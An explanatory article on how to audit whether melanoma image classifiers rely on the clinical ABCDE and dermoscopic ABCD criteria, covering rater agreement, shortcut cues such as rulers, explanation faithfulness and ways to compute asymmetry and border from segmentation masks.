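# Checking whether a skin-lesion classifier follows the ABCDE criteria for melanoma

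## The clinical rules, the classifiers and the reason to check

Melanoma is a cancer of the skin's pigment-producing cells. Doctors can usually cure it if they find it early. *Towards the automatic detection of skin lesion shape asymmetry* reports five-year survival of 98.4% for early-stage disease and 22.5% for disease that has spread to distant organs. But an early melanoma can look much like an ordinary mole. Since the 1980s, doctors have taught each other and the public a short list of visible warning signs called the ABCDE criteria. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to tell melanomas from moles in photographs, and in several published comparisons the networks have done as well as dermatologists.

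A network can reach the right answer for a poor reason. Checking a melanoma classifier against the ABCDE criteria means finding out which image features its answers depend on, and whether a doctor would accept them as signs of melanoma. This requires some knowledge of the two clinical rules, which share most of their letters, and of how a classifier learns its features.

### The naked-eye criteria

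A group at New York University devised the original four-letter rule in 1985 for physicians, novice dermatologists and lay people. The American Cancer Society promotes the rule to encourage people to have suspicious spots examined. *Melanoma Diagnosis Using Deep Learning and Fuzzy Logic* reports that the fifth letter was added in 2004. The criteria are as follows.

- A is asymmetry. The two halves of the lesion, on either side of an imaginary midline, do not match. Harmless moles are usually round and symmetric, whereas melanomas tend to grow unevenly.
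- B is border irregularity. The edge is ragged, notched or hard to trace.
- C is colour variation. The lesion contains several colours, especially black, grey or red, or parts of it have faded.
- D is diameter. The lesion is more than 6 mm across.
- E is evolution. The lesion is new, or it has changed over time.

The list has no points, weights or cut-off score, and it varies a little between authorities. The Altmeyers Encyclopedia, an online medical reference, sets D at more than 5 mm or growth in size, gives E as elevation, and ranks colour as the most important sign. An auditor who tests a classifier for "D" or "E" therefore has to say which version they mean. Doctors usually use the list to tell melanomas from moles, so *Passive versus active educational interventions for nevus and melanoma classification*, a trial that taught the rule to lay people, tested them only on photographs of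 those two kinds of lesion.

### The dermoscopy score

A clinical image shows what the naked eye or an ordinary camera records. Dermatologists often look more closely with a dermatoscope, a hand-held instrument that magnifies the skin about ten times through a glass plate, traditionally with oil or disinfectant underneath to make the outer layer of skin more translucent. It reveals fine structures in and just below that layer that the naked eye cannot see. A photograph taken through a dermatoscope is a dermoscopic image. According to *Visual Diagnosis of Dermatological Disorders* (2019), dermoscopic images also have a more controlled field of view than clinical images, which people take with different cameras and from different distances.

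Dermoscopy has its own ABCD rule. Stolz, Riemann and colleagues (1994), in *ABCD Rule of Dermatoscopy*, started from 31 features that they had graded on magnified pictures of 62 moles and 95 early melanomas. A multivariate analysis, which estimates how much each feature contributes when all of them are considered together, left four features and a weight for each. The result is a sum that a doctor can do in the consulting room:

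Total score = 1.3 × asymmetry + 0.1 × border + 0.5 × colours + 0.5 × structures

*The ABCD rule of dermatoscopy* (Nachbar, Stolz and colleagues, 1994) gives instructions for scoring a lesion, and a score above 5.45 suggests melanoma. The table lists these instructions beside the naked-eye criteria.

| Letter | Naked-eye criterion | Dermoscopy criterion | Points | Share of the total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
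| A | Halves do not match | Asymmetry of colour and structure across neither, one or both of two perpendicular axes | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2.6 |
| B | Ragged or irregular edge | Number of edge segments, out of eight, where the pigment pattern stops abruptly | 0 to 8 | 0 to 0.8 |
| C | Several colours | How many of six colours appear: white, red, light brown, dark brown, blue-grey, black | 1 to 6 | 0.5 to 3.0 |
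| D | Diameter over 6 mm | How many of five structures appear: pigment network, homogeneous areas, dots, globules, streaks | 1 to 5 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| E | Change over time | No counterpart | – | – |

To score asymmetry, the doctor places the two axes wherever they give the lowest score, so a lesion gets 2 points only if no placement makes it look symmetric.

A lesion with asymmetry on both axes, an abrupt edge in four segments, four colours and three structures scores 2.6 + 0.4 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 6.5, well into the range for melanoma. A symmetric lesion with no abrupt edge, two colours and two structures scores 0 + 0 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0, clearly in the benign range.

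The weights matter when comparing a classifier with this rule. Border has the longest scale but can add at most 0.8 to the total, while colour can add up to 3.0. Every lesion has at least one colour, so colour can make two lesions' scores differ by at most 2.5 points, about the same as asymmetry at 2.6. Among the lesions that Nachbar and colleagues illustrate, one benign mole had an abrupt edge in all eight segments and still scored only 3.3. One melanoma had no abrupt edge but scored 7.6, because it was asymmetric on both axes and contained all six colours. Border can change the classification only when the total is close to the cut-off. Another melanoma scored 5.6 and would have scored 4.8 without its 0.8 for border.

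B and D mean different things in the naked-eye rule and the dermoscopic rule. D is a width in millimetres in the first and a count of structures in the second. The two meanings of B can conflict, because a smooth, round, sharply cut edge is reassuring to the naked eye but can earn all eight points under the dermatoscope. Papers regularly mix up the rules. *Melanoma Diagnosis Using Deep Learning and Fuzzy Logic* credits the 1985 naked-eye rule to Stolz, whose rule is the dermoscopic one, and *A Comparison of Skin Lesions’ Diagnoses* presents an "ABCDE rule" in which the border earns its point for an abrupt cut-off of the pigment network. A claim that a model "uses the border" can therefore have either meaning, and the reader has to look up how the researchers computed the border.

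Nachbar and colleagues tested the dermoscopy rule by scoring patients' lesions before surgery and comparing the scores with the laboratory diagnosis. Of 69 melanomas, 64 scored above 5.45, and of 103 moles, 93 scored below it. The average score was 6.79 for melanomas and 4.27 for moles. The five melanomas that the rule missed all scored above 4.75, so Nachbar and colleagues treat scores from 4.75 to 5.45 as suspicious and advise removing those lesions too. Two of the five were nodular melanomas, a type that grows in depth, and they lacked the marked asymmetry and mixture of colours on which the score depends. If a classifier correctly identified such a tumour as melanoma, its result would differ from the rule's.

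The study included only lesions that surgeons had removed, so it left out many harmless moles that nobody saw reason to cut out. This limit also affects later comparisons. The rule is also meant only for lesions already judged to be melanocytic, meaning that they arise from pigment-producing cells, as moles and melanomas do. It does not cover seborrhoeic keratoses, which are warty growths, or pigmented basal cell carcinomas, though many classifiers have to deal with both.

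Doctors also learn other dermoscopic schemes, of which the 7-point checklist matters most for audits. It gives 2 points for each of three major signs (an atypical pigment network, a blue-white veil and an atypical pattern of blood vessels) and 1 point for each of four minor ones (irregular streaks, irregular dots or globules, irregular patches of pigment, and signs that part of the lesion has regressed). In the original version, a total of 3 or more suggests melanoma. The checklist leaves out asymmetry and diameter, so a model that matches it won't necessarily match either ABCD rule.

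### How a classifier gets its features

Engineers once built melanoma software much as Stolz and colleagues built their score. They wrote code to find the lesion's outline and measure its shape and colour, then passed those measurements to a statistical classifier. *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers* (Fujisawa, Inoue and Nakamura, 2019) mentions systems that extracted more than 50 such measurements from a single image. The developers of these programs could say which measurements went into the decision.

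Most current skin-lesion classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which work from the pixels. The network passes the image through layers of small filters, whose settings are adjustable numbers, often millions of them, and produces a score for each possible diagnosis. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. During training, the software compares these probabilities with the correct diagnosis, called the label, and adjusts the filter settings slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with the next images and goes through the whole collection many times.

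Developers usually use transfer learning. They take a network already trained to sort everyday photographs, replace its last part, and continue training it on skin images. Fujisawa and colleagues describe a well-known 2017 system whose developers trained it first on 1.28 million pictures of ordinary objects and then on 129,450 pictures of skin lesions. Fujisawa's group needed only 4,800 skin images for its own classifier.

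Nobody tells the network about asymmetry, borders or colours during training. Each image is labelled "melanoma" or "benign", and training favours whatever pattern in the pixels helps to predict that label. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues point out in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* that the researcher therefore has no control over which features the model selects. The network may well learn something like the dermatologist's criteria, since these are informative about the diagnosis. It may also learn a real sign of melanoma that no rule contains, or a peculiarity of the photographs.

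The choice of training images therefore matters a great deal, and most published models learn from the same few public sources. The largest is the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which gathers mainly dermoscopic images from clinics and studies in several countries and supplies the images for a series of public competitions. Its records can be detailed. One describes a 5 mm spot on the leg of a patient aged about 85 and gives the skin type, the kind of dermatoscope and a benign diagnosis confirmed by laboratory examination of tissue. But the archive does not represent the general population. Reimers and colleagues note that more than 9,000 of its first 10,000 images come from a single study of moles in children.

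HAM10000 is a smaller and tidier collection, and much of the research on auditing uses it. It contains 10,015 dermoscopic images in seven diagnostic classes, including melanoma and ordinary moles. Each image has a segmentation mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the lesion, so an auditor can measure the lesion's asymmetry or outline without tracing it by hand. Most records also give the patient's sex and approximate age.

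Labels vary in quality. According to DermNet, an online dermatology reference, the "ground truth" for an image is either an expert's opinion or the result of a laboratory examination of the tissue. The laboratory result is stronger, but Fujisawa and colleagues point out that doctors cannot ethically cut out every harmless mole to get one.

### Reading the performance figures

Developers report a classifier's success with standard measures, including sensitivity, the share of melanomas it calls melanoma, and specificity, the share of benign lesions it calls benign. The dermoscopy rule, like a classifier, produces a score and needs a cut-off. With a cut-off of 5.45, the rule had a sensitivity of 92.8% (64 of 69 melanomas) and a specificity of 90.3% (93 of 103 moles) in the study by Nachbar and colleagues. Lowering the cut-off to 4.75 raises sensitivity to 100%, because all 69 melanomas score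 above it, but also causes more false alarms among the moles. Every classifier involves this trade-off, so a sensitivity figure means little without the corresponding specificity.

The AUC (area under the curve) does not require a cut-off. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion. Suppose two melanomas score 0.9 and 0.4, and two moles score 0.6 and 0.1. The melanoma scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

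Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who sort the same items, such as two dermatologists, or a dermatologist and a computer program. Raw agreement can flatter them. If each of two doctors calls 80 lesions in 100 asymmetric, they will agree on about 68 by luck alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Kappa takes this out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

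If the two doctors actually agree on 84 lesions, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Audits need kappa because doctors apply the clinical rules differently.

Classifiers do well by these standards. Fujisawa and colleagues cite a comparison on dermoscopic images in which a network had a sensitivity of 88.9% and a specificity of 82.5%, against 86.6% and 71.3% for 58 dermatologists. Stanford University (2024) gives a rougher sense of ordinary practice, reporting on a review of 12 studies in which practitioners without AI assistance recognised about 75% of skin cancers and correctly cleared about 81.5% of people who had none. However, Fujisawa and colleagues caution that most studies comparing classifiers with physicians did not verify their results on outside data.

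### The ruler beside the lesion

Doctors are more likely to measure a lesion that worries them than one that looks harmless, and the ruler often ends up in the photograph. In a large collection of images, rulers will therefore appear more often beside cancers, and a network that learns to detect rulers will predict the labels a little better.

In *Interpretations are useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) found this in images from the ISIC archive. In what they call a very rough count, 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones showed some kind of ruler, and both of the networks they examined had learned to use the difference. A model that could see only the ruler would have an AUC of 0.54, hardly better than guessing. But the ruler matters more when a model combines it with other evidence, because on that count it is 2.6 times as common beside cancers. Suppose a model would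 otherwise give a lesion a 20% chance of being cancer, or odds of 1 to 4. If rulers are unrelated to everything else in the picture, seeing one multiplies the odds by 2.6 and raises the probability to about 39%, even though the lesion is the same.

The problem persists in newer methods and models. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a skin-lesion network with an internal unit that responded to measurement scale bars. The network relied on this unit slightly more for melanoma than for other diagnoses. *CAMEO* (2026) still lists rulers among the recurring false cues in dermoscopy collections, and notes that a balanced test on images from the same source as the training data does not expose such cues. The test images come from the same clinics with the same habits, so the ruler still predicts the diagnosis and the score stays high.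 When a patient photographs a mole at home, no worried doctor has put a ruler beside it, so the model loses that part of its apparent accuracy.

A feature like this, which predicts the diagnosis in the training data but has no medical bearing on it, is a shortcut. Rulers are a particular problem when checking for the ABCDE criteria because doctors use them to measure D, the lesion's diameter. A network that gives a higher score when a ruler is in the image can appear to be using diameter, when it is only using a sign that a doctor was suspicious.

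## Deciding what would count as following the rules

Researchers who write that a melanoma classifier follows the ABCDE criteria may mean only that it responds to the mole and not the background, or they may mean that it weighs asymmetry against colour much as the dermoscopy score does. These claims need different evidence, so an auditor has to choose one before testing. The auditor also needs to know how well the criteria work, because doctors disagree about how to score them and some melanomas do not show them.

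### Five claims of rising strength

The table sets out five claims, with asymmetry as the example. Each asserts more than the one above it.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The prediction comes from the lesion, not its surroundings | Altering the background barely changes the prediction, while altering the lesion changes it a lot |
| Encoding | The model's internal activity carries information about asymmetry | A simple second model can predict the asymmetry of new lesions from that activity |
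| Dependence | The prediction changes when asymmetry changes | A comparison of images that differ in asymmetry but match in other relevant features |
| Direction | More asymmetry raises the melanoma score | The sign of the change, across the whole range of asymmetry and in different groups of lesions |
| Weighting | Asymmetry matters about as much, relative to the other criteria, as it does in the clinical rule | The size of the change for every criterion, on a common scale |

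Many studies check only where in the image a classifier focuses. Paccotacya-Yanque, Bissoto and Avila (2024), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, reviewed 42 studies that applied explanation methods to classifiers of dermoscopic images. In 18 of them, the researchers used the method only to show that the classifier focused on the lesion or part of it. A classifier could do this while ignoring asymmetry, because it could be using the lesion's colour, texture, size or outline instead. Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues object that such an explanation amounts to saying the classifier predicts melanoma because there is a skin lesion.

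Showing that a network encodes a criterion does not show that its diagnosis depends on that criterion, because a network can carry information that has no effect on its output. For example, a network first trained on everyday photographs already responds to edges, colours and shapes. After that network is trained further on skin images, a second model might still be able to recover a lesion's asymmetry from its activity, even if the layers that produce the diagnosis do not use it.

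Dependence on one criterion is hard to test because the criteria tend to occur together. Suppose a model uses only colour, and the asymmetric lesions in the test set also have more colours. The model will give the asymmetric lesions higher scores, so a simple comparison will make it appear to use asymmetry. To avoid this, the auditor has to change asymmetry alone or compare lesions with similar colours.

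A model can also depend on a criterion but apply it in the opposite direction to the clinical rule. For example, if the training images included many large seborrhoeic keratoses and few large melanomas, a larger diameter would predict a benign label, and the model might learn to give larger lesions lower melanoma scores.

The weighting claim applies only to the dermoscopy score, since the naked-eye list has no weights. In a model that matched the score, one extra point for asymmetry would shift the output 13 times as far as one extra abrupt edge segment, and 2.6 times as far as one extra colour. An auditor would measure these shifts in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), because the same shift in log-odds changes a probability very little when it is already close to 0 or 1. The sizes of the shifts matter because a model could respond to every criterion in the right direction and still rely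 almost entirely on colour.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a doctor, and faithful if it describes what the model did. Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues show how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. They trained a network to separate melanomas from benign lesions, reaching an AUC of about 0.90, and applied several explanation methods to it.

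One method, CME, uses a list of concepts supplied by the researchers, in this case 25 concepts from a collection of 870 dermoscopic images scored on the 7-point checklist. CME first estimates these concepts from the network's internal activity, then builds a decision tree that predicts the network's output from them. A dermatologist can follow the tree from one familiar feature to the next. Another method, ICE, searches the network's activity for recurring patterns without a supplied list. For the benign class, the most important patterns it found included coloured patches and skin hair.

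The tree is the more plausible of the two explanations. But every branch has to use one of the supplied concepts, so the tree could not show whether the network relied on coloured patches. Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues warn that forcing a network's activity into human concepts can mislead people into believing that the network is working as they want. The tree also reproduced the network's outputs imperfectly, with an AUC of 0.88. ICE only approximates the network too, so its result is not proof either. To settle the matter, an auditor would have to remove the patches from benign images and check whether the network's scores changed.

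### How far dermatologists agree on the criteria

An auditor often needs doctors to score the test images as a comparison for the model. Those scores depend heavily on which doctor gives them.

Naldi, Falgheri and colleagues (2018), in *Perception of ABC (Asymmetry, Borders and Color) Parameters*, tested the naked-eye criteria with seven experienced dermatologists, using photographs of 12 moles and 11 thin melanomas. They wanted the dermatologists to judge each feature without being influenced by their overall impression of the lesion. For symmetry and border, they traced each outline, filled it in black and made all the silhouettes the same size. For colour, they hid the real outline behind a regular rounded one. The dermatologists judged each feature as present or absent twice, three weeks apart. In a final session, they diagnosed the lesions from the original photographs.

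For the dermoscopic criteria, Argenziano, Soyer and colleagues collected scores over the internet from 40 experienced dermatoscope users in *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions* (2003). Their figures below for individual criteria come from 85 melanocytic lesions. Carrera, Marchetti and colleagues ran a larger study, *Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma* (2016), with 477 lesions and 130 readers, most of them regular dermoscopy users. They report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) instead of kappa. Like kappa, the ICC is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

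| What the readers judged | Naked eye, 7 dermatologists (kappa, two sessions) | Dermoscopy, 40 experts (kappa) | Dermoscopy, 130 readers (ICC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 0.21 and 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Border | 0.52 and 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Colour | 0.36 and 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Number of dermoscopic structures | – | 0.25 | – |
| Diagnosis | 0.63 | 0.48 with the ABCD rule, 0.55 by overall pattern | – |

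Border has the highest agreement of the three naked-eye criteria but the lowest of the dermoscopy criteria, probably because B means something different in each. Judging whether a black silhouette has a ragged edge is much easier than counting the segments in which a pigment pattern stops abruptly. Agreement is no higher overall for the features of the 7-point checklist. In the study by Argenziano and colleagues, kappa was 0.45 for an atypical pigment network, 0.33 for a blue-white veil and 0.24 for irregular patches of pigment.

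Doctors agree with their own earlier scores more than they agree with each other. When Argenziano's experts scored 20 of the lesions a second time, kappa between an expert's first and second scores was typically 0.82 for asymmetry and 0.60 to 0.64 for the other three ABCD features. Much of the disagreement between doctors therefore seems to come from applying different standards, and a model trained on one doctor's scores may learn that doctor's standards.

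Experts agree more when the examples are clearer. For *Expert agreement on the presence and spatial localization*, 25 experts submitted images they considered good examples of 31 dermoscopic features, and agreement was good to excellent for 14 of them. This suggests that experts share a definition of those 14 features when the case is clear, but an audit also has to deal with ordinary lesions. Carrera and colleagues suggest several other causes for the low agreement in their study, including uneven training and differences between the readers' screens. The evidence is also fairly limited. Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022), in *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, note that in most earlier studies each observer evaluated fewer than 50 cases.

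An auditor can reduce the noise by averaging several readers. If a single reader's scores have reliability r, and readers make independent errors, the average of n readers has this reliability:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If we use Carrera's ICCs as r, the reliability of asymmetry scores rises from 0.37 with one reader to 0.75 with five and 0.88 with twelve. For dermoscopic border scores, the same numbers of readers give 0.16, 0.49 and 0.70. A weak match between a model and one doctor's border scores is therefore poor evidence against the model.

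### How accurate each criterion is

Even a perfectly scored criterion only partly separates melanomas from moles. Healio (2015), a medical news service, reports the sensitivity and specificity of each naked-eye criterion when used by dermatologists, from a review by an American Academy of Dermatology task force. The last two columns of the table, calculated from those figures, give the factor by which to multiply the odds of melanoma when a doctor finds the sign, and when a doctor looks for it and does not find it.

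| Criterion | Sensitivity | Specificity | Odds multiplied by, if present | Odds multiplied by, if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 57% | 72% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Border | 57% | 71% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Colour | 65% | 59% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Diameter | 90% | 63% | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Evolution | 84% | 90% | 8.4 | 0.2 |

Evolution is by far the most informative sign when present, but a classifier cannot observe it in a single photograph. The other four signs are less informative than even a ruler in the picture, which multiplied the odds of melanoma by 2.6 in a rough count by Rieger and colleagues. The figures come from different sets of lesions, so the comparison is loose, but it helps explain why training can favour a shortcut over a real sign.

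Carrera and colleagues calculated odds ratios for dermoscopic features, which compare the odds of melanoma in lesions with a feature to the odds in a reference group. The odds of melanoma were 4.9 times as high in lesions with a pattern asymmetric on both axes as in lesions with a symmetric pattern. The odds ratio for asymmetry of the outline alone was 3.2.

Border and colour fit the rule less neatly. Compared with lesions that had no abrupt edge segments, the odds ratio for melanoma rose to 3.3 at six segments and then fell to 1.9 at eight. Argenziano and colleagues similarly found that three to five segments favoured melanoma, while six to eight made no clear difference. Yet the dermoscopy score adds 0.1 for every segment, up to eight. These data do not support an auditor's expectation that a model's melanoma score should keep rising with the border count.

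The score also gives every colour the same 0.5 points. In Carrera's data, white, blue, black and red each roughly doubled the odds of melanoma, whereas light brown was more common in moles. A model that responded to blue and ignored light brown would depart from the rule but might still be using colour sensibly. Each of these odds ratios covers a single feature, whereas Stolz and colleagues derived their weights by considering the features together, so the ratios cannot simply replace the weights.

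The rule as a whole also did worse than in its original test. Using the cut-off of 4.75, which caught every melanoma in Nachbar's study, Carrera and colleagues found a sensitivity of 74.8% and a specificity of 59.4%. The AUC was 0.66. They calculated each score from the majority opinion on each feature, and their collection contained many difficult lesions and few ordinary moles. Both choices may have affected the result, but classifiers also have to deal with difficult lesions.

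### How experts recognise a melanoma

Experienced dermatologists often do not work through the ABCDE criteria. In *First prospective study of the recognition process of melanoma in dermatological practice* (2005), 135 dermatologists recorded their immediate impressions of 4,036 moles and melanomas that surgeons later removed. They told the two apart by the overall pattern, by whether the lesion differed from the patient's other moles, and by knowing of a recent change. Analysis of the ABCD features, singly or together, did not seem to play a major role.

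Naldi's results are consistent with this. The seven dermatologists agreed more closely on the diagnosis than on symmetry or colour, and their judgement that a silhouette was asymmetric had no clear association with their diagnosis of melanoma. But the study included only 23 lesions, so it could easily have missed a moderate association. Carrera and colleagues raise a problem with using doctors' scores as the standard, because a doctor may reach a diagnosis first and then look for criteria that fit it. The criteria will then seem to predict the diagnosis better than they would if doctors scored them independently of the diagnosis.

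Dermatologists call a mole that looks unlike a person's other moles an "ugly duckling". *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma* traces the idea to a 1998 article co-written by the French dermatologist JJ Grob. The idea is based on the assumption that one person's moles tend to look alike, so one that looks different is suspicious. It might be pink among brown moles, or large among small ones, but there is no strict definition of how different it must be. If all of a patient's moles look atypical, one more atypical mole is less worrying by this method, whereas the ABCDE criteria are thought to overestimate the risk in such patients.

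A classifier that receives a close-up of one lesion has no information about neighbouring lesions, so it cannot use the ugly duckling sign. It cannot use evolution either. Its input therefore lacks two of the three things the dermatologists relied on.

### Melanomas that break the rules

Some melanomas lack the features that the rules require; small ones, for example, fail the diameter test. The test's sensitivity of 90% implies that about one melanoma in ten was too small to meet it. *Early diagnosis of cutaneous melanoma* (2004) reviewed the evidence on melanomas 6 mm across or less and still found no support for lowering the limit.

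Nodular melanomas can be symmetric and even in colour, like the two that the dermoscopy rule missed in Nachbar's study.

Amelanotic melanomas have little or no pigment, so a doctor may see none of the dark or mixed colours that C describes. Under the dermatoscope, a symmetric, evenly pink melanoma with no abrupt edge and one countable structure would score 0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, far below either cut-off. A doctor may still catch it using the ugly duckling sign, which *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* recommends for melanomas that do not fit the ABCDE criteria.

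Close agreement with the rule would be a fault on tumours like these, so an auditor should report the results for them separately. This requires a test set that includes such tumours, and many test sets leave them out. Carrera and colleagues, for instance, excluded amelanotic melanomas and all lesions on the face, palms and soles.

### Should a model follow the rules?

Some researchers want a classifier to use concepts that doctors already use. Their main argument is that a doctor can then check individual answers. If the output lists asymmetry, four colours and a blue-white veil, the doctor can look at the lesion and disagree. With CME, a specialist can also correct a concept and see how the prediction changes. If the output is just a probability of cancer, such as 39%, the doctor cannot tell whether it came from the lesion or from a ruler beside it.

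Doctors would often disagree about the correction. Two experts might change the same lesion's border score in opposite directions. There is also little evidence that explanations improve doctors' decisions. *Explainable artificial intelligence in skin cancer recognition* (Hauser, Kurz and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 37 studies and found only three that measured the performance and confidence of people using a diagnostic system with explanations.

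Opponents regard the rules as teaching aids. The New York group wrote the naked-eye list for non-specialists and the public, and Carrera and colleagues describe the dermoscopic schemes as tools to help novices. Experts do better without them. In Argenziano and colleagues' study, judging the overall pattern gave a sensitivity of 83.7% and a specificity of 83.4%. The ABCD rule, the 7-point checklist and a third scheme had similar sensitivity but 12 to 13 percentage points lower specificity.

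The rules also omit some signs of melanoma. In Carrera's study, the feature most strongly associated with melanoma was marked architectural disorder, meaning a chaotic overall arrangement, which had an odds ratio of 6.6 and which the ABCD rule does not score directly. White shiny structures, which dermatologists described after the main schemes appeared, had an odds ratio of 2.5. A model that reproduced the rule exactly could rank lesions no better than the rule does, so a more accurate model has to measure the same features more reliably or use something else. Experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy a model loses when its developers force it to work through named concepts.

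A model that is allowed to use features outside the ABCDE criteria, such as white shiny structures, can also use rulers in the images. Dermatologists who rely on overall pattern have learned it from patients and can usually disregard a sticker on the skin, but a network's training does not distinguish medical signs from clinic habits such as photographing lesions with a ruler. Someone therefore has to examine each unlisted feature and decide whether it is medically relevant. This can be difficult, since readers barely agreed on when white shiny structures were present (ICC 0.16).

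Both sides have a point, but they are mostly arguing about different claims. A doctor can check a model's answers only if its predictions depend on recognisable signs in the right direction and don't depend on shortcuts. This doesn't require the model to weigh the signs as Stolz's formula does, and there is good reason not to insist on that weighting, because the formula is only modestly accurate on difficult lesions. If a model weighs the signs differently, the auditor should find out why before counting that as a failure.

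### What to fix before testing

An auditor who chooses the standard after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the model meets, so it is safer to write down five things beforehand.

The claim should be specific enough for a test to prove it false. "The model uses asymmetry" is too vague. A better version is "In images of moles and melanomas, making the pattern asymmetric on both axes without changing the colours raises the model's melanoma score."

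Each criterion needs a source and a definition. Like B and D, asymmetry has two meanings, since it may refer to the outline or to the pattern inside it. The name "7-point checklist" is also ambiguous because it can refer to the dermoscopic checklist or the Glasgow checklist, which has the same scoring. Pulse, a magazine for British general practitioners, describes the Glasgow version, which covers naked-eye signs and symptoms such as a change in size, oozing and a diameter of 7 mm or more.

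The test images determine how widely the result applies. The auditor should state whether the images are clinical or dermoscopic, which diagnoses and body sites they cover, how difficult the lesions are to diagnose, and whether the images come from the same clinics as the training images. A test of agreement with the dermoscopy score should use only images of melanocytic lesions.

Thresholds include the cut-off for a positive result, such as 4.75 or 5.45 for the dermoscopy score, and the smallest effect that will count as dependence. Where the test compares a model with doctors, the doctors' agreement with each other is a sensible reference. Argenziano's experts reached a kappa of 0.41 on asymmetry, so if a model had to reach 0.8 with a single expert, most experts would fail the same test.

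Controls show whether the audit method works. For a positive control, the auditor could train a copy of the classifier on images in which most melanomas have a small green square in one corner, and confirm that adding the square raises the copy's melanoma score. A sound method should indicate that this copy uses the square. For a negative control, the auditor could apply the same method to the original classifier, after confirming that adding a square leaves its scores unchanged. If the method indicates that the original also uses the square, the auditor cannot trust its findings about asymmetry or colour.

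## Measuring each criterion in an image

Once the definitions are fixed, an auditor needs a value for each criterion in every test image. A formula can compute it from the pixels, a doctor can supply it, or a model trained on images and text can estimate it. Errors in these values can hide the classifier's dependence on a criterion or make the classifier appear to depend on one it doesn't use.

Most of the formulas start from a segmentation mask. HAM10000 comes with masks, but for other images the software often makes its own by finding the brightness level that best separates dark pixels from light ones. *MelanomaNet* (Ilyosbekov, 2025) describes a system that prints ABCDE scores beside a classifier's predictions, and warns that automated segmentation can fail when a lesion has low contrast. Melanomas with little pigment are one example.

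### Asymmetry

Reimers and colleagues flip the mask along an axis and divide the area shared by the mask and its mirror image by the total area the two cover together. This ratio, the intersection over union, is 1 for a perfectly symmetric shape. They test an axis at every whole degree and count the lesion as symmetric about an axis if the ratio is above 0.9, so it fails when more than about 5% of its area has no mirror counterpart. Their score is the number of perpendicular axes that pass, so 2 means symmetric, unlike in the dermoscopy rule, where 2 points mean asymmetric.

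McGill, Khreis and Radaideh (2026), in *A Machine Vision Approach to Preliminary Skin Lesion Assessments*, set the limit at 0.85 and test only the lesion's long axis and the axis perpendicular to it. A lesion with a ratio of 0.87 on both axes is symmetric by their standard but may be asymmetric by the previous program's. Ilyosbekov uses the horizontal and vertical axes of the picture, so the result depends on how the photographer held the camera. An ellipse twice as long as it is wide is symmetric, but if it lies at 45 degrees in the picture, flipping it across either of those axes gives a ratio of only 0.42.

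All three programs measure only the outline. They would count a round lesion that is black on one side and light brown on the other as symmetric, although it would score points for colour asymmetry under the dermoscopy rule. *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025) instead compares each pixel with its mirror pixel, adds up the differences and divides by the lesion's area. This score includes the pattern inside the lesion, but uneven lighting or a hair across one half will also raise it.

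The mask is another source of error, because people draw different outlines. *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2025) compared masks for 2,394 dermoscopic images, each of which had two to five masks. It used the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Only 344 images had an average Dice above 0.95, which corresponds to an intersection over union of about 0.9. In the other 86%, the annotators' outlines typically overlapped less than a lesion and its mirror image must overlap to pass the 0.9 test. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since an outline drawn slightly too large all the way round is just as symmetric.

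Outlines of malignant lesions disagreed more, with an average Dice of 0.753 against 0.791 for benign ones. If careless outlines tend to look lopsided, melanomas will seem more asymmetric partly because they are harder to trace. A classifier that recognises melanomas by colour could then appear to respond to asymmetry.

### Border

For the border, Reimers and colleagues use a standard measure of how compact a shape is:

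border = 4π × area / perimeter²

The value is highest for a circle and falls as the outline gets longer relative to the area inside it.

| Shape | Value |
|---|---|
| Circle | 1.00 |
| Smooth ellipse, twice as long as wide | 0.84 |
| Circle with a ragged edge that makes the outline 9% longer | 0.84 |
| Square | 0.79 |
| Smooth ellipse, three times as long as wide | 0.66 |

The formula's value depends on both elongation and irregularity, so a long, smooth mole can get the same value as a round lesion with a ragged edge, or a lower one. An auditor can reduce the effect of elongation by dividing the lesion's value by that of a smooth ellipse with the same proportions.

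The formula also describes only the shape of the outline, which can be round whether the pigment stops sharply or fades into the skin. Reimers and colleagues present the measure as a substitute for the dermoscopic B, but results based on it are more informative about the naked-eye B.

Even the perimeter is uncertain, because the edge of a mask is a staircase of square pixels. If the software counts pixel sides, a circle has the same perimeter as the square drawn around it and scores 0.62 instead of 1. *GraphDerm* (Yousefzadeh, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2025) mentions another scheme, which adds 1 for each straight step between neighbouring pixels and 1.41 for each diagonal one. A large circle then scores about 0.90. It's worth testing the software on a drawn circle before measuring any lesions.

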